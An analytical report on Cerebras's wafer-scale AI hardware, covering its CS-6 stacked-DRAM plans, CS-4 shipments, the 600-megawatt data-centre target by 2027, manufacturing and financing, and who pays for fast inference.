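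The WSE-3 launch is a useful test of what Cerebras means by a doubling. Wong (2024), in *Cerebras Introduces ‘World’s Fastest AI Chip’ and New AI Server*, reported the company's claim of twice the performance of the WSE-2. Cerebras added that power would stay the same, and Cherney, in *Chip startup Cerebras launches new AI processor*, that the price would too. The hardware largely matched the claims about performance and power:

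| | WSE-2 | WSE-3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on ordinary data | 7.5 petaflops | 15.6 petaflops | 2.1 times |
| System power | 23 kW | 23–25 kW | About the same |
| SRAM | 40 GB | 44 GB | 1.1 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 20 PB/s | 21.6 PB/s | 1.1 times |

Gwennap gives the WSE-2's arithmetic speed and power. Arithmetic speed, which matters most for training and prefill, did double. But memory bandwidth, which Cerebras now calls the determining factor in speed, rose by only about 8%. Cerebras's promise for the CS-5 is more useful to buyers because it specifies tokens per second on named models.

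Claims about model size have been a poorer guide to what customers could use. In 2024 Cerebras said the CS-3 could train models with up to 24 trillion parameters. Two years later, according to Xie and colleagues, the largest model in full production on its public inference service had 120 billion parameters, and the largest in preview had 355 billion. Training and inference have different limits, and Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, arrived soon afterwards. But the 24 trillion figure was what the CS-3 could support in principle, and the 50 trillion figure for the CS-5 is probably theoretical too.

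None of this shows whether Cerebras can deliver a new chip on a date set a year ahead, because it made the 2024 claims when it launched the WSE-3. Its record on dates in 2026 is mixed. The joint service with AMD started on time, but the one with Amazon slipped by more than half a year. At Hot Chips, Cerebras did not say whether it had working samples of the new engine. If the first wafers have a flaw that requires new masks, making and testing another batch would take several months, which could easily push a launch planned for late 2027 into 2028.

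## What would stacking DRAM on the wafer change in the CS-6?

Cerebras plans to give the CS-6 far more memory by stacking DRAM on a wafer of SRAM and cores, with "ultra-high-bandwidth connections" between the two. More of each model would then fit on one wafer, and the company expects a system about a tenth the size to do the same job. It says the work began in 2024.

Cerebras did not give the capacity, bandwidth, power or number of DRAM layers, or name a memory supplier or a date. Tom's Hardware places the CS-6 two generations after the CS-4. The CS-5 is due in 2027, so the CS-6 would arrive in 2028 at the earliest, and probably later if Cerebras keeps taking two or three years over each new wafer. In May, Xie and colleagues described a Cerebras concept that bonds a whole DRAM wafer onto the processor, and they doubted its timing and feasibility.

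### Why the memory has to go on top

The wafer is already full, so extra SRAM has to take space from the cores. The CS-5 is unlikely to ease this constraint much, because it stays on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, according to 杨's report on Cerebras's November earnings call.

GPU makers add memory by placing HBM stacks beside the chip, but a wafer has too little edge for its area. Its four sides total about 860 millimetres, enough for about 78 stacks if each is 11 millimetres wide. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* gives the limit for a standard HBM4 stack as 2 terabytes per second. All 78 would supply about 160 terabytes per second, less than half a percent of what the Turbo's SRAM delivers. Data for the middle of the wafer would also have to cross about 10 centimetres of silicon. Memory on the wafer's face can connect directly to every part of the wafer.

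Stacking would also let Cerebras use less of the wafer for SRAM and more for compute, with DRAM replacing the lost capacity, which is how ServeTheHome understood the plan. If Cerebras removed half of the WSE-3's SRAM, 22 gigabytes would remain, and the cores could grow from 50% of the area to 75%. The wafer could then do 1.5 times as much arithmetic, which would help most with prefill, but it would also produce more heat.

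Both outlets mention a smaller processor as another possibility, and Tom's Hardware suggests that Cerebras could then make more processors from a limited supply of wafers. Cerebras would have to cut the processor's area roughly in half to get two from each wafer, since a processor 20% smaller would still use up a whole one. In its own write-up, the company promises a smaller system, not a smaller chip. It is more likely to save silicon by using fewer wafers for each model.

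### Two designs to compare it with

d-Matrix, a Silicon Valley start-up, presented a stacked-memory chip called Raptor at the same Hot Chips conference. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a 4-nanometre processor die sitting on a custom DRAM die. Each card has 32 gigabytes of DRAM and 100 terabytes per second of bandwidth. That is a ninth of the memory of Nvidia's Rubin GPU and five times the bandwidth.

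Samsung's zHBM is at an earlier stage. HBM normally connects to a processor through an interposer, a slab of silicon wiring under both. Samsung wants to remove the interposer and put the memory directly on the processor. 许 reports in *Hot Chips深度* that Samsung aims for at least 2.3 times the bandwidth of HBM5, a future generation of ordinary HBM, with about 70% less memory power.

| | d-Matrix Raptor | Samsung zHBM | Cerebras CS-6 |
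|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the DRAM | Under the processor | On top of the processor | On the wafer |
| DRAM layers | One in the 32 GB card | About four at present heat limits | Not disclosed |
| Distance between connections | 36 micrometres | Under 6 micrometres | Not disclosed |
| Energy to move one bit | 0.37 picojoules | About 0.5 picojoules (target) | Not disclosed |
| Expected date | Racks in late 2027 | None given | None given |

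Raptor is the more useful guide to what is possible soon. *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 2026) describes Pavehawk, a test chip that d-Matrix built to prove the stacking before using it in Raptor. d-Matrix planned to send the finished Raptor design to the factory before the end of 2026. The company projects about 1,000 tokens per second per user on a 3-trillion-parameter model with a million-token context, but HotHardware noted that nobody seemed to have seen a live demonstration.

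Xie and colleagues say that Nvidia will also stack memory on a future version of Groq's chips, the LP40, but will use extra SRAM instead of DRAM. That keeps SRAM's speed but adds much less capacity per layer than DRAM would.

### How many wafers would a trillion parameters need?

Raptor's figures allow a rough illustration. Its bandwidth is 32.6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of silicon, so a 100-terabyte card uses about 3,070 square millimetres to hold 32 gigabytes. One DRAM layer of that density, covering a Cerebras wafer, would hold

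$$32\ \text{GB} \times \frac{46{,}225\ \text{mm}^2}{3{,}070\ \text{mm}^2} \approx 480\ \text{GB}$$

and deliver about 1,500 terabytes per second. (If d-Matrix counted the processor's silicon as well as the DRAM's, both numbers would double.) These are assumptions for the sake of the example, not CS-6 specifications. The number of wafers needed just to store the weights would be:

| Model | 44 GB of SRAM | 480 GB, one DRAM layer | 960 GB, two DRAM layers |
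|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 4-bit | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8-bit | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 trillion parameters, 4-bit | 35 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 trillion parameters, 4-bit | 114 | 11 | 6 |

For the largest model, a single layer of DRAM already gives the tenfold reduction that Cerebras promises. Cerebras could therefore meet its claim about size with DRAM no better than what d-Matrix plans to ship in 2027, although it would have to make that DRAM work across a whole wafer.

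The spare memory may matter as much as the smaller number of wafers. *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips* (Owen, 2026) quotes an October explanation from Cerebras that on-chip memory "sets the ceiling on concurrent requests". After storing a trillion parameters at 4 bits, 12 of today's wafers have 28 gigabytes left for KV caches. Two wafers with one DRAM layer each would have 460 gigabytes of DRAM left, enough to give each of 60 users more than 7 gigabytes.

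### Joining the wafers

Chipmakers can cut up the DRAM wafer, test the dies and place only the good ones on the processor. Joining two whole wafers in one step is faster, but it also attaches the bad DRAM dies.

Bandwidth depends heavily on how closely the connections are spaced. At Raptor's spacing of 36 micrometres, about 770 connections fit in a square millimetre. Hybrid bonding allows many more because it needs no solder. A factory polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, then presses them together so that their insulating layers stick. Heat then makes the copper pads expand and fuse. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure*, a 2026 paper on simulating 3D-DRAM accelerators, gives 110,000 connections per square millimetre at a spacing of 3 micrometres. At that density, a whole Cerebras wafer would have about 5 billion connections.

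All of them have to line up. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius, and the edge of the processor is 107 millimetres from its centre. If one wafer were a single degree warmer than the other, the pads at the edge would be off by

$$107\ \text{mm} \times 2.6 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.28\ \text{micrometres}$$

A few degrees could therefore push pads 3 micrometres apart out of line.

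Bonding can distort the wafers too. They usually touch at the centre first, and the bond spreads outwards as a wave, which can stretch the silicon slightly or trap a bubble. A factory making ordinary chips can throw away the few that a bubble ruins, but Cerebras can't throw away part of its processor. This is the main reason Xie and colleagues have doubts. They accept that bonding wafers is an established process but point out that a wafer is not normally a single chip.

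The yields also multiply. If $Y_p$, $Y_d$ and $Y_b$ are the chances that a processor wafer, a DRAM wafer and a bond are good, a stack with $n$ DRAM layers works with probability

$$Y = Y_p\,(Y_d\,Y_b)^n$$

With hypothetical values of 98%, 95% and 95%, the yield is 88% for one layer and 65% for four. A failed bond would also ruin good wafers, though a processor wafer costs little compared with the rest of the machine.

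A DRAM wafer can reach a yield like 95% only if it tolerates defects, as the processor does. Raptor does this with spare capacity. Each of its DRAM dies has 840 independent blocks, called banks, but needs only 768. If 1% of banks were faulty, only about one die in 4,600 would have no faults, but the 72 spares could easily replace the eight or so bad banks on an average die. Switches in the die skip a faulty bank and shift its work to the next, so every channel keeps its full bandwidth. Cerebras has years of experience with this kind of repair, so yield looks like a more manageable problem than heat.

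Memory can also fail later. Meta attributed about 17% of the unplanned interruptions in training Llama 3 to HBM, according to Micron, as cited by 许. If a fault in the CS-6's DRAM were too large for the spares, a technician would have to replace the whole backpack.

### Keeping the DRAM cool

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell regularly by reading and rewriting it. Leakage grows quickly with temperature. d-Matrix says that its cells hold their data for 32 milliseconds at 85 °C but only 4 milliseconds at 105 °C, so the hotter memory needs refreshing eight times as often. The processor can't access a bank while it is being refreshed. d-Matrix reorganised its error correction to reduce this work, and it says refreshing now takes up less than 1.4% of bandwidth even at 105 °C.

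Refreshing is therefore affordable up to a point, but the DRAM still has to stay below some maximum temperature. d-Matrix puts the limit for liquid cooling at 0.5 watts per square millimetre, with one layer of DRAM under the processor and the memory below 100 °C. Across a Cerebras wafer, that allows

$$0.5\ \text{W/mm}^2 \times 46{,}225\ \text{mm}^2 \approx 23\ \text{kW}$$

This is about what a CS-3 draws, but only half the estimated 45 kilowatts for a Turbo wafer. Cerebras would have to cool the stack much better than d-Matrix does or give up much of the clock speed it gained with the CS-4.

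Colder water would help. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras's Oklahoma data centre supplies its wafers with water at about 21 °C, while Nvidia's racks accept up to 45 °C. If d-Matrix's limit assumes 45 °C water, the colder supply would raise it from 0.5 to about 0.7 watts per square millimetre. That would allow 33 kilowatts but would require running more chillers.

The position of the DRAM makes a difference as well. In the CS-4, power enters through one face of the wafer and heat leaves through the other. DRAM on the cooling side would have all the processor's heat passing through it. The temperature rise across a layer is

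$$\Delta T = \frac{q\,d}{k}$$

where $q$ is the heat per unit of area, $d$ the thickness and $k$ the thermal conductivity. Silicon itself conducts heat well, but the wiring and insulation between layers do not. At the Turbo's heat output, 10 micrometres of material that conducts about as well as glass would add roughly 10 °C per layer, before counting hot spots.

DRAM on the power side would leave the processor next to the cold plate, as in Raptor. But tens of thousands of amperes would then have to pass through the memory in through-silicon vias, copper wires that run vertically through the chip. The vias' resistance would bring back some of the losses that Cerebras avoided by moving the CS-4's converters closer to the wafer.

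Heat also limits the height of the stack. Samsung's figure for zHBM is about four layers, compared with 12 or 16 in ordinary HBM. *DeepStack* (2026), a simulation study of stacked-DRAM processors, found that effective bandwidth began to fall beyond about nine layers, mainly because of a shortage of buffers for data on its way from memory. A wafer with 44 gigabytes of SRAM is unlikely to run out of buffers, so heat would probably limit Cerebras's stack first. But the study found fewer thermal violations when decoding for small batches of users, which is the work Cerebras machines mostly do.

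### How much speed would it give up?

Cerebras says that the CS-6 will expand memory "without sacrificing the locality that makes wafer scale fast". This is believable as a statement about distance, since each core could have DRAM directly above or below it. But DRAM that is close to a core is still much slower than SRAM. A good way to compare memories of different sizes is the time it takes to read everything in them once:

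| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM on a Turbo wafer | 44 GB | 43,200 TB/s | 1 microsecond |
| Stacked DRAM on a Raptor card | 32 GB | 100 TB/s | 320 microseconds |
| HBM on a Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15,000 microseconds |

Stacked DRAM is about 300 times slower than SRAM by this measure, and nearly 50 times faster than HBM.

The effect on users would be much smaller than 300-fold, because today's wafers spend so little time reading memory. Take Kimi K2.6, which reads about 16 gigabytes of 4-bit weights per token. On two wafers with the assumed 480 gigabytes each, every layer would have a thirtieth of a wafer, with about 50 terabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth. Since the layers run one after another, reading the weights would take

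$$\frac{16\ \text{GB}}{50\ \text{TB/s}} = 320\ \text{microseconds}$$

With SRAM on 12 wafers, it could take as little as 2. But a pass through this model on a CS-4 probably takes about 1.5 milliseconds in all, so the DRAM would make each pass about a fifth longer. The operator would need two wafers instead of 12, and each wafer would produce about five times as many tokens. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the rest of the work takes no longer on a sixth of the cores, and it ignores the extra experts that speculative decoding requires.

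Heat could easily slow the CS-6 more than the DRAM's bandwidth would. If Cerebras had to halve the clock speed to stay within d-Matrix's limit, the 1.5 milliseconds would become 3, and users would get less than half the CS-4's speed.

Cerebras could reduce the DRAM penalty by keeping the most frequently used data in SRAM. In gpt-oss-120b, every token uses the same attention and output weights, about 3 gigabytes in total, but only 1/32 of the 61 gigabytes of experts. The shared weights would easily fit in SRAM, and the experts could stay in DRAM. SK Hynix, another large memory maker, expects a similar split for inference in general, with a small pool of very fast memory and cheaper memory for the rest.

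Energy is another reason to keep some SRAM. ServeTheHome gives about 0.05 picojoules per bit for SRAM, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for stacked DRAM and 2.5 to 5 for HBM4 systems. Moving 1,500 terabytes per second at Raptor's 0.37 picojoules per bit would take around 4.4 kilowatts. Matching the SRAM's full bandwidth of 43,200 terabytes per second would take 128 kilowatts, far more than any wafer could use.

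### Buying DRAM in a shortage

In November, Feldman told investors that the memory shortage would last until 2028 and that this was an opportunity for Cerebras because, unlike its rivals, it does not depend on HBM. By stacking DRAM, the CS-6 would give up part of that advantage. 许 reports that HBM prices have risen about sevenfold and that a new memory factory takes about two years to build, even on an aggressive schedule.

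Cerebras is already less protected from rising memory prices than Feldman implied. Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the cost of parts for a CS-3 and its companion memory server from $350,000 to $450,000 because memory prices rose.

The CS-6 should at least need less DRAM silicon than GPUs do for the same amount of processor silicon. According to Micron, the memory in a GPU package with four 12-layer HBM stacks uses about eight times as much silicon as the GPU. A wafer with one DRAM layer would use about as much silicon for memory as for the processor, and a wafer with four layers would use about four times as much.

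But Cerebras would need a memory maker to design DRAM that matches the wafer's layout, rather than buying standard chips, and to reserve factory capacity for a customer much smaller than Nvidia. Samsung says that zHBM requires memory and processor designers to plan wiring, power and cooling together from the start, and a wafer-scale version would need at least as much cooperation. Smaller firms may be more willing. PieceMakers, a Taiwanese designer backed by the memory maker Nanya, is developing custom DRAM that bonds directly to processors. *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that this DRAM should ship in 2027. But PieceMakers is targeting small devices first, so it would still have to show that it can supply whole wafers for a data-centre machine.

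## Has the CS-4 shipped, and can Cerebras reach 600 megawatts by the end of 2027?

Cerebras promised at launch to ship the first CS-4s before the end of September 2026, and Futurum described the machine as "shipping this quarter". As of early December, Cerebras does not appear to have announced a delivery. ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026), a report on the third-quarter results of 12 November, says Cerebras will switch from the CS-3 to the CS-4 in the first quarter of 2027.

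Both dates could be right. Cerebras could have sent one rack to a friendly customer in September and still plan to build in volume from January. A few early racks would hardly show in its third-quarter hardware revenue of $86 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that the parts for three wafers and their memory servers cost about $1.35 million, so a CS-4 rack would sell for around $2.2 million at the 39% gross margin Cerebras earned on hardware in the second quarter.

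Most customers were still getting CS-3s, though. InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis* puts the company's fourth-quarter revenue forecast at $310 to $330 million. Cloud revenue should stay near the third quarter's $145 million, according to ServerNews, which leaves $165 to $185 million for hardware, about twice the previous quarter's total. Most of those machines are presumably CS-3s, since the switch to the CS-4 comes only in the following quarter.

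The announcement with Nvidia on 1 December is consistent with this, because the joint system starts with the CS-3 and adds the CS-4 in 2027. But it is weak evidence about shipments, because engineers need months to make two companies' machines work together and would naturally have started with the one they had. Cerebras could still have shipped a few CS-4s, even though the first joint product didn't include them.

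In August, Cerebras's managers expected to launch the CS-5, the successor to the CS-4, in the second half of 2027, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. By November, ServerNews reported that production would start by the middle of the year. If both dates hold, Cerebras will build CS-4s for only about half a year before the CS-5 arrives, and much of the 600 megawatts could power CS-3s and CS-5s instead.

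### What do the 600 megawatts measure?

A data-centre operator can use "capacity" to mean a signed contract, a building with power, a hall full of working machines, or machines that customers are paying for. The total in Cerebras's August results combined live sites with contracts for delivery by the end of 2027. A week later, Feldman said he expects to deliver 600 megawatts of computing capacity by that date, according to Webull's *Cerebras Extends the Lead In Fast Inference Space with New Launch*. A new lease adds to the August total once signed, but counts toward the 600 megawatts only when the machines are running.

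By November, the total had grown to 700 megawatts. ServerNews reports that most of this is already under contract and will be running by the middle of 2027. InTickers gives the end of 2027 as the date for all 700 megawatts and calls the total "gross" capacity, which probably means it includes power for cooling.

Cerebras did not say how much computing capacity was live in late 2026, but its accounts allow two rough estimates. At the end of June, it owned property and equipment worth $987 million. If all of that were CS-3s with their memory servers, at $450,000 each, Cerebras would have about 2,200 machines drawing 50 megawatts. The total could be higher, because some machines were probably built for less when memory was cheaper, and Cerebras also rents some from customers. But the $987 million must include things other than CS-3s, which would lower the estimate.

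The second estimate uses revenue. Cerebras (2026) valued its 750-megawatt contract with OpenAI at more than $20 billion, or about $27 million per megawatt. Assuming that revenue is spread over three to five years, each megawatt brings in $5 to $9 million a year. Third-quarter cloud revenue of $145 million, or $580 million annualized, would then correspond to 65 to 110 megawatts. This is only a rough guess, because other customers may pay quite different prices. Still, both methods suggest that Cerebras was running between a tenth and a fifth of the 600 megawatts.

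### Where are the data centres?

On the August earnings call, Feldman named 13 places where Cerebras had data centres running or under contract, according to Zhitong Finance:

| Region | Places |
|---|---|
| United States | Alabama, Dallas, Denver, Minneapolis, Santa Clara, Stockton |
| Canada | Manitoba, Montreal, Saskatchewan, Toronto |
| Europe | Finland, France, Norway |

The list leaves out the Oklahoma data centre that Xie and colleagues described. In November, Cerebras was also close to signing a contract in São Paulo, its first in South America.

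Across 13 locations, 600 megawatts averages about 46 megawatts each. Feldman called this an advantage over companies that train models. Training one large model may require a single site of a gigawatt or more, while Cerebras can serve users from many smaller sites, including ones of little use to a training company. However, it has to manage more landlords, power companies and building crews at once.

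The sites differ a lot in size. In July, Cerebras (2026) announced plans for 200 megawatts in Europe by the end of 2027. The site in Mikkeli, Finland, has 165 megawatts, according to ServerNews. If the 200 megawatts include it, the other European sites total only 35.

More than 75% of the planned capacity, or at least 525 of 700 megawatts, will be outside the United States. ServerNews says politics has made data centres harder to build in the US. If Europe still accounts for about 200 megawatts, the other 325 must come mostly from Canada, unless Cerebras has large sites elsewhere that it has not named. Canada may therefore matter more to the plan than Europe, although Cerebras has said much less about its Canadian sites.

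### How many machines would fill 600 megawatts?

A CS-4 rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so if the racks could use all the power,

$$\frac{600{,}000\ \text{kW}}{130\ \text{kW}} \approx 4{,}600\ \text{racks}$$

with about 13,800 wafers. In practice, some of the electricity goes to chillers, pumps and fans, and some turns into heat in transformers and backup systems. Engineers describe this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power entering the building divided by the power reaching the computers. At a PUE of 1.25, a plausible value for a modern site, the computers get 480 of the 600 megawatts. Cerebras uses colder water than Nvidia's racks need, which tends to raise the PUE, but cold winters in Finland, Norway and Canada should lower it again.

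Partner chips also take a share, because the GPUs that process prompts sit in the same halls. In the earlier example of a fivefold gain, the wafers had been spending 84% of their time on prompts and GPUs did that work with a twenty-second of the power. In that case, the GPUs would need

$$\frac{0.84/22}{0.84/22 + 0.16} \approx 19\%$$

of the power for computing, or about a fifth.

| Assumption | Power for CS-4 racks | Racks | Wafers |
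|---|---|---|---|
| CS-4 racks use everything | 600 MW | 4,600 | 13,800 |
| PUE of 1.25 | 480 MW | 3,700 | 11,100 |
| PUE of 1.25, a fifth of computing power for GPUs | 384 MW | 3,000 | 8,900 |

The last row has the fewest wafers but could well serve the most customers, because those wafers only have to decode. Network switches and memory servers would use a little more power in every case. A site could run more wafers if it used CS-3s instead, since each draws only about 23 kilowatts. With 480 megawatts for computing, it could run almost 21,000 of them, at half the speed.

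### Are there enough buildings?

Cerebras itself says that this is the main problem. After first-quarter results, Dina quoted Feldman as saying that "buildings are the limiting factor", and he repeated the point in August. Cerebras's behaviour supports the claim. It rented back systems it had sold to cloud customers, at a higher cost than running its own, because it had no other quick way to serve more users. Some customers who wanted to buy machines could not take them because their own data centres were late.

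By November the shortage was holding back sales. ServerNews reports that Cerebras lacked the capacity for a full launch of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, including for the newer Astra model, although it was technically able to run the model. Cloud revenue was expected to stay flat for a quarter for the same reason.

The schedule has already slipped somewhat. In August, Cerebras's managers expected more data centres with the company's own machines to open in the fourth quarter. In November, they said capacity would start to grow in December at the earliest. ServerNews reported that signing contracts and opening sites had both taken longer than planned, and that about 5% of Cerebras's customer contracts by value might be late enough to be cancelled, though none had been.

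How much more delay could the plan absorb? Suppose Cerebras had 90 megawatts running at the start of December 2026, near the middle of the revenue-based estimate, and was due to reach 700 at a steady pace by the end of 2027. It would have to add about 47 megawatts a month, roughly one average site. Then the effect of a delay across all the sites would be:

| Average delay | Running at the end of 2027 |
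|---|---|
| None | 700 MW |
| 2 months | about 610 MW |
| 3 months | about 560 MW |
| 6 months | about 420 MW |

The extra 100 megawatts signed since August therefore give Cerebras about two months of slack, or more if most of the capacity arrives by mid-2027. But the sites differ in size, so the effect of a delay depends on which one is late. Losing an average site would still leave about 650 megawatts, while a late opening in Finland alone would leave 535, assuming that the 700 includes it. ServerNews names Canada, France and Norway as the places where new sites should open within months, so Finland will probably open later and have less time to recover from a delay.

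A building also needs a grid connection before anyone can use it. A developer can finish a hall sooner by hiring more electricians, but has little control over when a utility installs a substation. Nexus racks are quicker to install, which helps only once the building is connected.

Feldman said in August that Cerebras still had a lot to learn about building data centres at the end of 2025 but had since become skilled at it. The company now has staff on the sites every day and a standard process for choosing a location, installing machines and connecting customers. These changes should help, but November's delays came after Feldman's statement. Cerebras looks more likely to have 400 to 600 megawatts running at the end of 2027 than the full 700, and reaching 600 would require it to meet its deadlines much more reliably than it did in 2026.

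### Are there enough wafers and factories?

Wafer supply looks like the smaller problem. Cerebras says it has secured what it needs from TSMC but gives no number. It avoids the shortages of 3-nanometre capacity, HBM and CoWoS, TSMC's method for joining GPUs to their memory. Because the CS-5 stays at 5 nanometres, Cerebras would not have to switch to a different production line halfway through 2027.

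The quantities are also modest. At about $20,000 each, 11,100 wafers would cost $222 million. Twice as many, to allow for slow ones, would cost $444 million, if TSMC had the capacity to make them. Time is a harder limit than price because a wafer takes months to make. TSMC would have to start the last ones by about the summer of 2027 for Cerebras to test them, build the machines and install them by December.

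Turning wafers into machines is a bigger job. Robert Komin, Cerebras's chief financial officer, said in August that manufacturing capacity had reached four times its level in the first half of 2025. He expected it to end 2026 at more than ten times its level at the start of the year, then grow another three to four times with factory space that Cerebras had already contracted for 2027. Cerebras has not disclosed the capacity figures behind these multiples, so they do not directly show whether it can build 11,100 machines.

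Its accounts give some idea of the starting point. In the first half of 2025, the hardware that Cerebras sold cost $95 million to make. At $350,000 to $450,000 per machine, that is 210 to 270 machines, or 35 to 45 a month. This leaves out machines for its own cloud, and output may have grown by the start of 2026, but "cost of revenue" also covers more than parts. Taking 35 to 45 a month as the rate at the beginning of 2026, the plan would work out like this:

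1. Ten times that rate gives 350 to 450 machines a month by the end of 2026.
2. Another three to four times gives 1,050 to 1,800 a month by the end of 2027.
3. With steady growth between the two, Cerebras would build about 8,400 to 13,500 machines during 2027, counting one wafer as one machine.

This is about what the 600 megawatts require. The machines Cerebras has already installed reduce the number it still needs. But it also has to build machines for customers who run them in their own data centres, such as Amazon, and machines finished in late December would not be running by the end of the year. The factories therefore seem to have enough capacity in theory, but little to spare.

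Added capacity also doesn't guarantee more output, because a new production line needs trained workers, parts and working test equipment. In 2027 the line would also have to switch from the CS-3 to the CS-4 and then to the CS-5 while production was growing fast. Keeping the same rack should make the switch to the CS-5 easier. According to ServerNews, Feldman attributed the fairly low margin on hardware to this expansion and denied that poor yields were the cause.

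Cerebras would need even more wafers if the ones in use failed quickly. Culper Research, an investment firm that profits if Cerebras's share price falls, claims that the wafers fail after about two years. If this were true, a fleet of 11,100 wafers would need around 5,500 replacements a year to stay the same size.

### Can Cerebras pay for it?

At $450,000 per wafer, the parts for 11,100 wafers would cost about $5 billion. Cerebras had enough money for the machines at the end of June. It held $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, about $0.7 billion of it restricted, and could borrow another $850 million.

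Buildings could cost more than that. At $10 million per megawatt, a common rule of thumb, building and equipping data centres for 600 megawatts would cost another $6 billion. The total would exceed Cerebras's savings if it had to pay the full amount. It will not, because landlords finance some buildings and recover the money through rent, and Komin said the company's largest customer would reimburse a large part of the construction spending. He also argued that Cerebras spends less per megawatt than most AI clouds because it gets its own machines at cost. This is true of the wafers, but not of the GPUs it buys from its partners.

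Spending has to rise quickly in any case. Cerebras bought $549 million of property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. Spreading $5 billion over the 18 months to the end of 2027 would take about $1.7 billion every half-year, roughly three times the first-half figure, excluding buildings. After the third-quarter results, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that Cerebras was evaluating its financing options. The company is therefore unlikely to run out of money before it has the first few hundred megawatts, but it may need to borrow or issue shares to finish the plan and keep growing in 2028.

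### OpenAI's order is larger than the target

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported in January that Cerebras would host 750 megawatts of computing power for OpenAI, built in stages through 2028. Even if all 600 megawatts that Cerebras plans to have by the end of 2027 went to OpenAI, Cerebras would still have to supply another 150 megawatts in 2028.

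The gap may be wider, because the 750 megawatts might cover only the computers. In that case, at a PUE of 1.25, Cerebras needs about 940 megawatts of gross capacity for OpenAI alone. ServerNews also reports that the two companies expanded their agreement in the third quarter.

The machines for Amazon's Bedrock service will go into Amazon's own data centres, so they will use some of Cerebras's factory output but none of the 600 megawatts. Other cloud customers, such as the coding companies Cognition and Lovable, will need a share. If they got a fifth of the 600 megawatts, OpenAI would have 480 at the end of 2027, and Cerebras would have to add at least 270 more for OpenAI during 2028. Cerebras says it is considering further sites with gigawatts of capacity in total, but those deals may not happen, and any site meant to help supply OpenAI by 2028 will need a grid connection soon.

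## Who buys this speed, and does selling it pay?

All this construction pays off only if customers keep paying more for fast answers than for slow ones. Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary* compares AI with web search, where Google showed that even short delays made people use the service less. But most people read fewer than ten tokens per second, and an ordinary GPU service already writes about 100, so someone reading a chatbot's answer soon stops noticing extra speed. Speed is worth more when a program has to wait for the output before it can continue.

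### A task with 50 calls

A coding agent calls the model for its next step, runs a test or opens a file, then calls the model again with the result. Each call depends on the one before, so the agent can't make them in parallel.

Suppose a task takes 50 calls, the model writes 500 tokens per call, and reading the prompt and running the tools take another 2 seconds each time:

| Speed | Time spent writing | Everything else | Total |
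|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens/s | 250 seconds | 100 seconds | 350 seconds |
| 500 tokens/s | 50 seconds | 100 seconds | 150 seconds |
| 2,000 tokens/s | 12.5 seconds | 100 seconds | 112.5 seconds |
| 4,000 tokens/s | 6 seconds | 100 seconds | 106 seconds |

At 2,000 tokens per second the model writes 20 times as fast as at 100, but the task finishes only about three times as fast. Most of that gain comes by 500 tokens per second, which saves 200 seconds, while going from 500 to 2,000 saves less than 40 more. The speedup is larger if the model reasons at length before each step. With 5,000 tokens per call, the task takes 43 minutes at 100 tokens per second and under 4 minutes at 2,000.

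A developer who costs $90 an hour and waits while a model generates 25,000 tokens would save about $6 of working time if the speed rose from 100 to 2,000 tokens per second. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million, those tokens would cost 25 cents. Paying ten times as much would add $2.25, which is still less than the value of the time saved. But if a GPU service offered 500 tokens per second at the ordinary price, going to 2,000 would save only 94 cents of the developer's time, too little to justify the extra $2.25. A customer whose agent runs overnight has no reason to pay extra, because nobody is waiting for the result.

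Voice assistants need speed to shorten the silence before the first word. People speak at about three tokens per second, so any modern system can keep up once it starts talking. But if the model reasons for 500 tokens before it answers, the user waits 5 seconds at 100 tokens per second and a quarter of a second at 2,000.

Security software that checks messages before letting them through also needs a fast model, because a slow one would hold up a company's ordinary traffic. Cerebras names the security company CrowdStrike as a customer for this kind of inline checking.

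### How much extra does a fast token have to earn?

A machine set up for speed produces fewer tokens in total, so each one has to sell for more. With the H200s' slow setting in the MeshRT tests as the baseline, these are the prices per token that would bring in equal revenue for about the same rated power:

| System and setting | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total | Price needed |
|---|---|---|---|
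| H200, tuned for throughput | 107 | 137,536 | 1 |
| CS-3, tuned for throughput | 564 | 158,701 | 0.9 times |
| CS-3, tuned for speed | 1,647 | 58,305 | 2.4 times |
| H200, tuned for speed | 276 | 5,523 | 25 times |

The best economic argument for the wafer is probably that a GPU operator has to charge 25 times as much to sell a modest speed, while a Cerebras operator can sell a much higher speed at 2.4 times the price. But the comparison covers only decode and leaves out the price of the machines. GPUs are also far better at processing prompts, so the real premium for Cerebras has to be somewhat higher.

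There is decent evidence that customers pay more for speed. Artificial Analysis found Cerebras to be the most expensive per task of 15 services running the same open model, yet Cerebras still cannot build capacity fast enough. *Form 10-Q* (2026), Cerebras's first-quarter regulatory filing, reports higher cloud prices than a year earlier and nearly triple the cloud revenue. (Cerebras also says there that its cloud margins improved, but its own figures show a fall from 68% to 49%.) Xie and colleagues cite the premium-priced "fast modes" that AI companies now offer as proof that users will pay for speed.

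Some of this demand may not be for speed. According to Wheatley, Feldman told analysts in November that long waits for GPUs and their higher cost create an opening for Cerebras to sell hardware. Some buyers may want whatever AI hardware they can get, and they could leave once GPUs become easier to buy.

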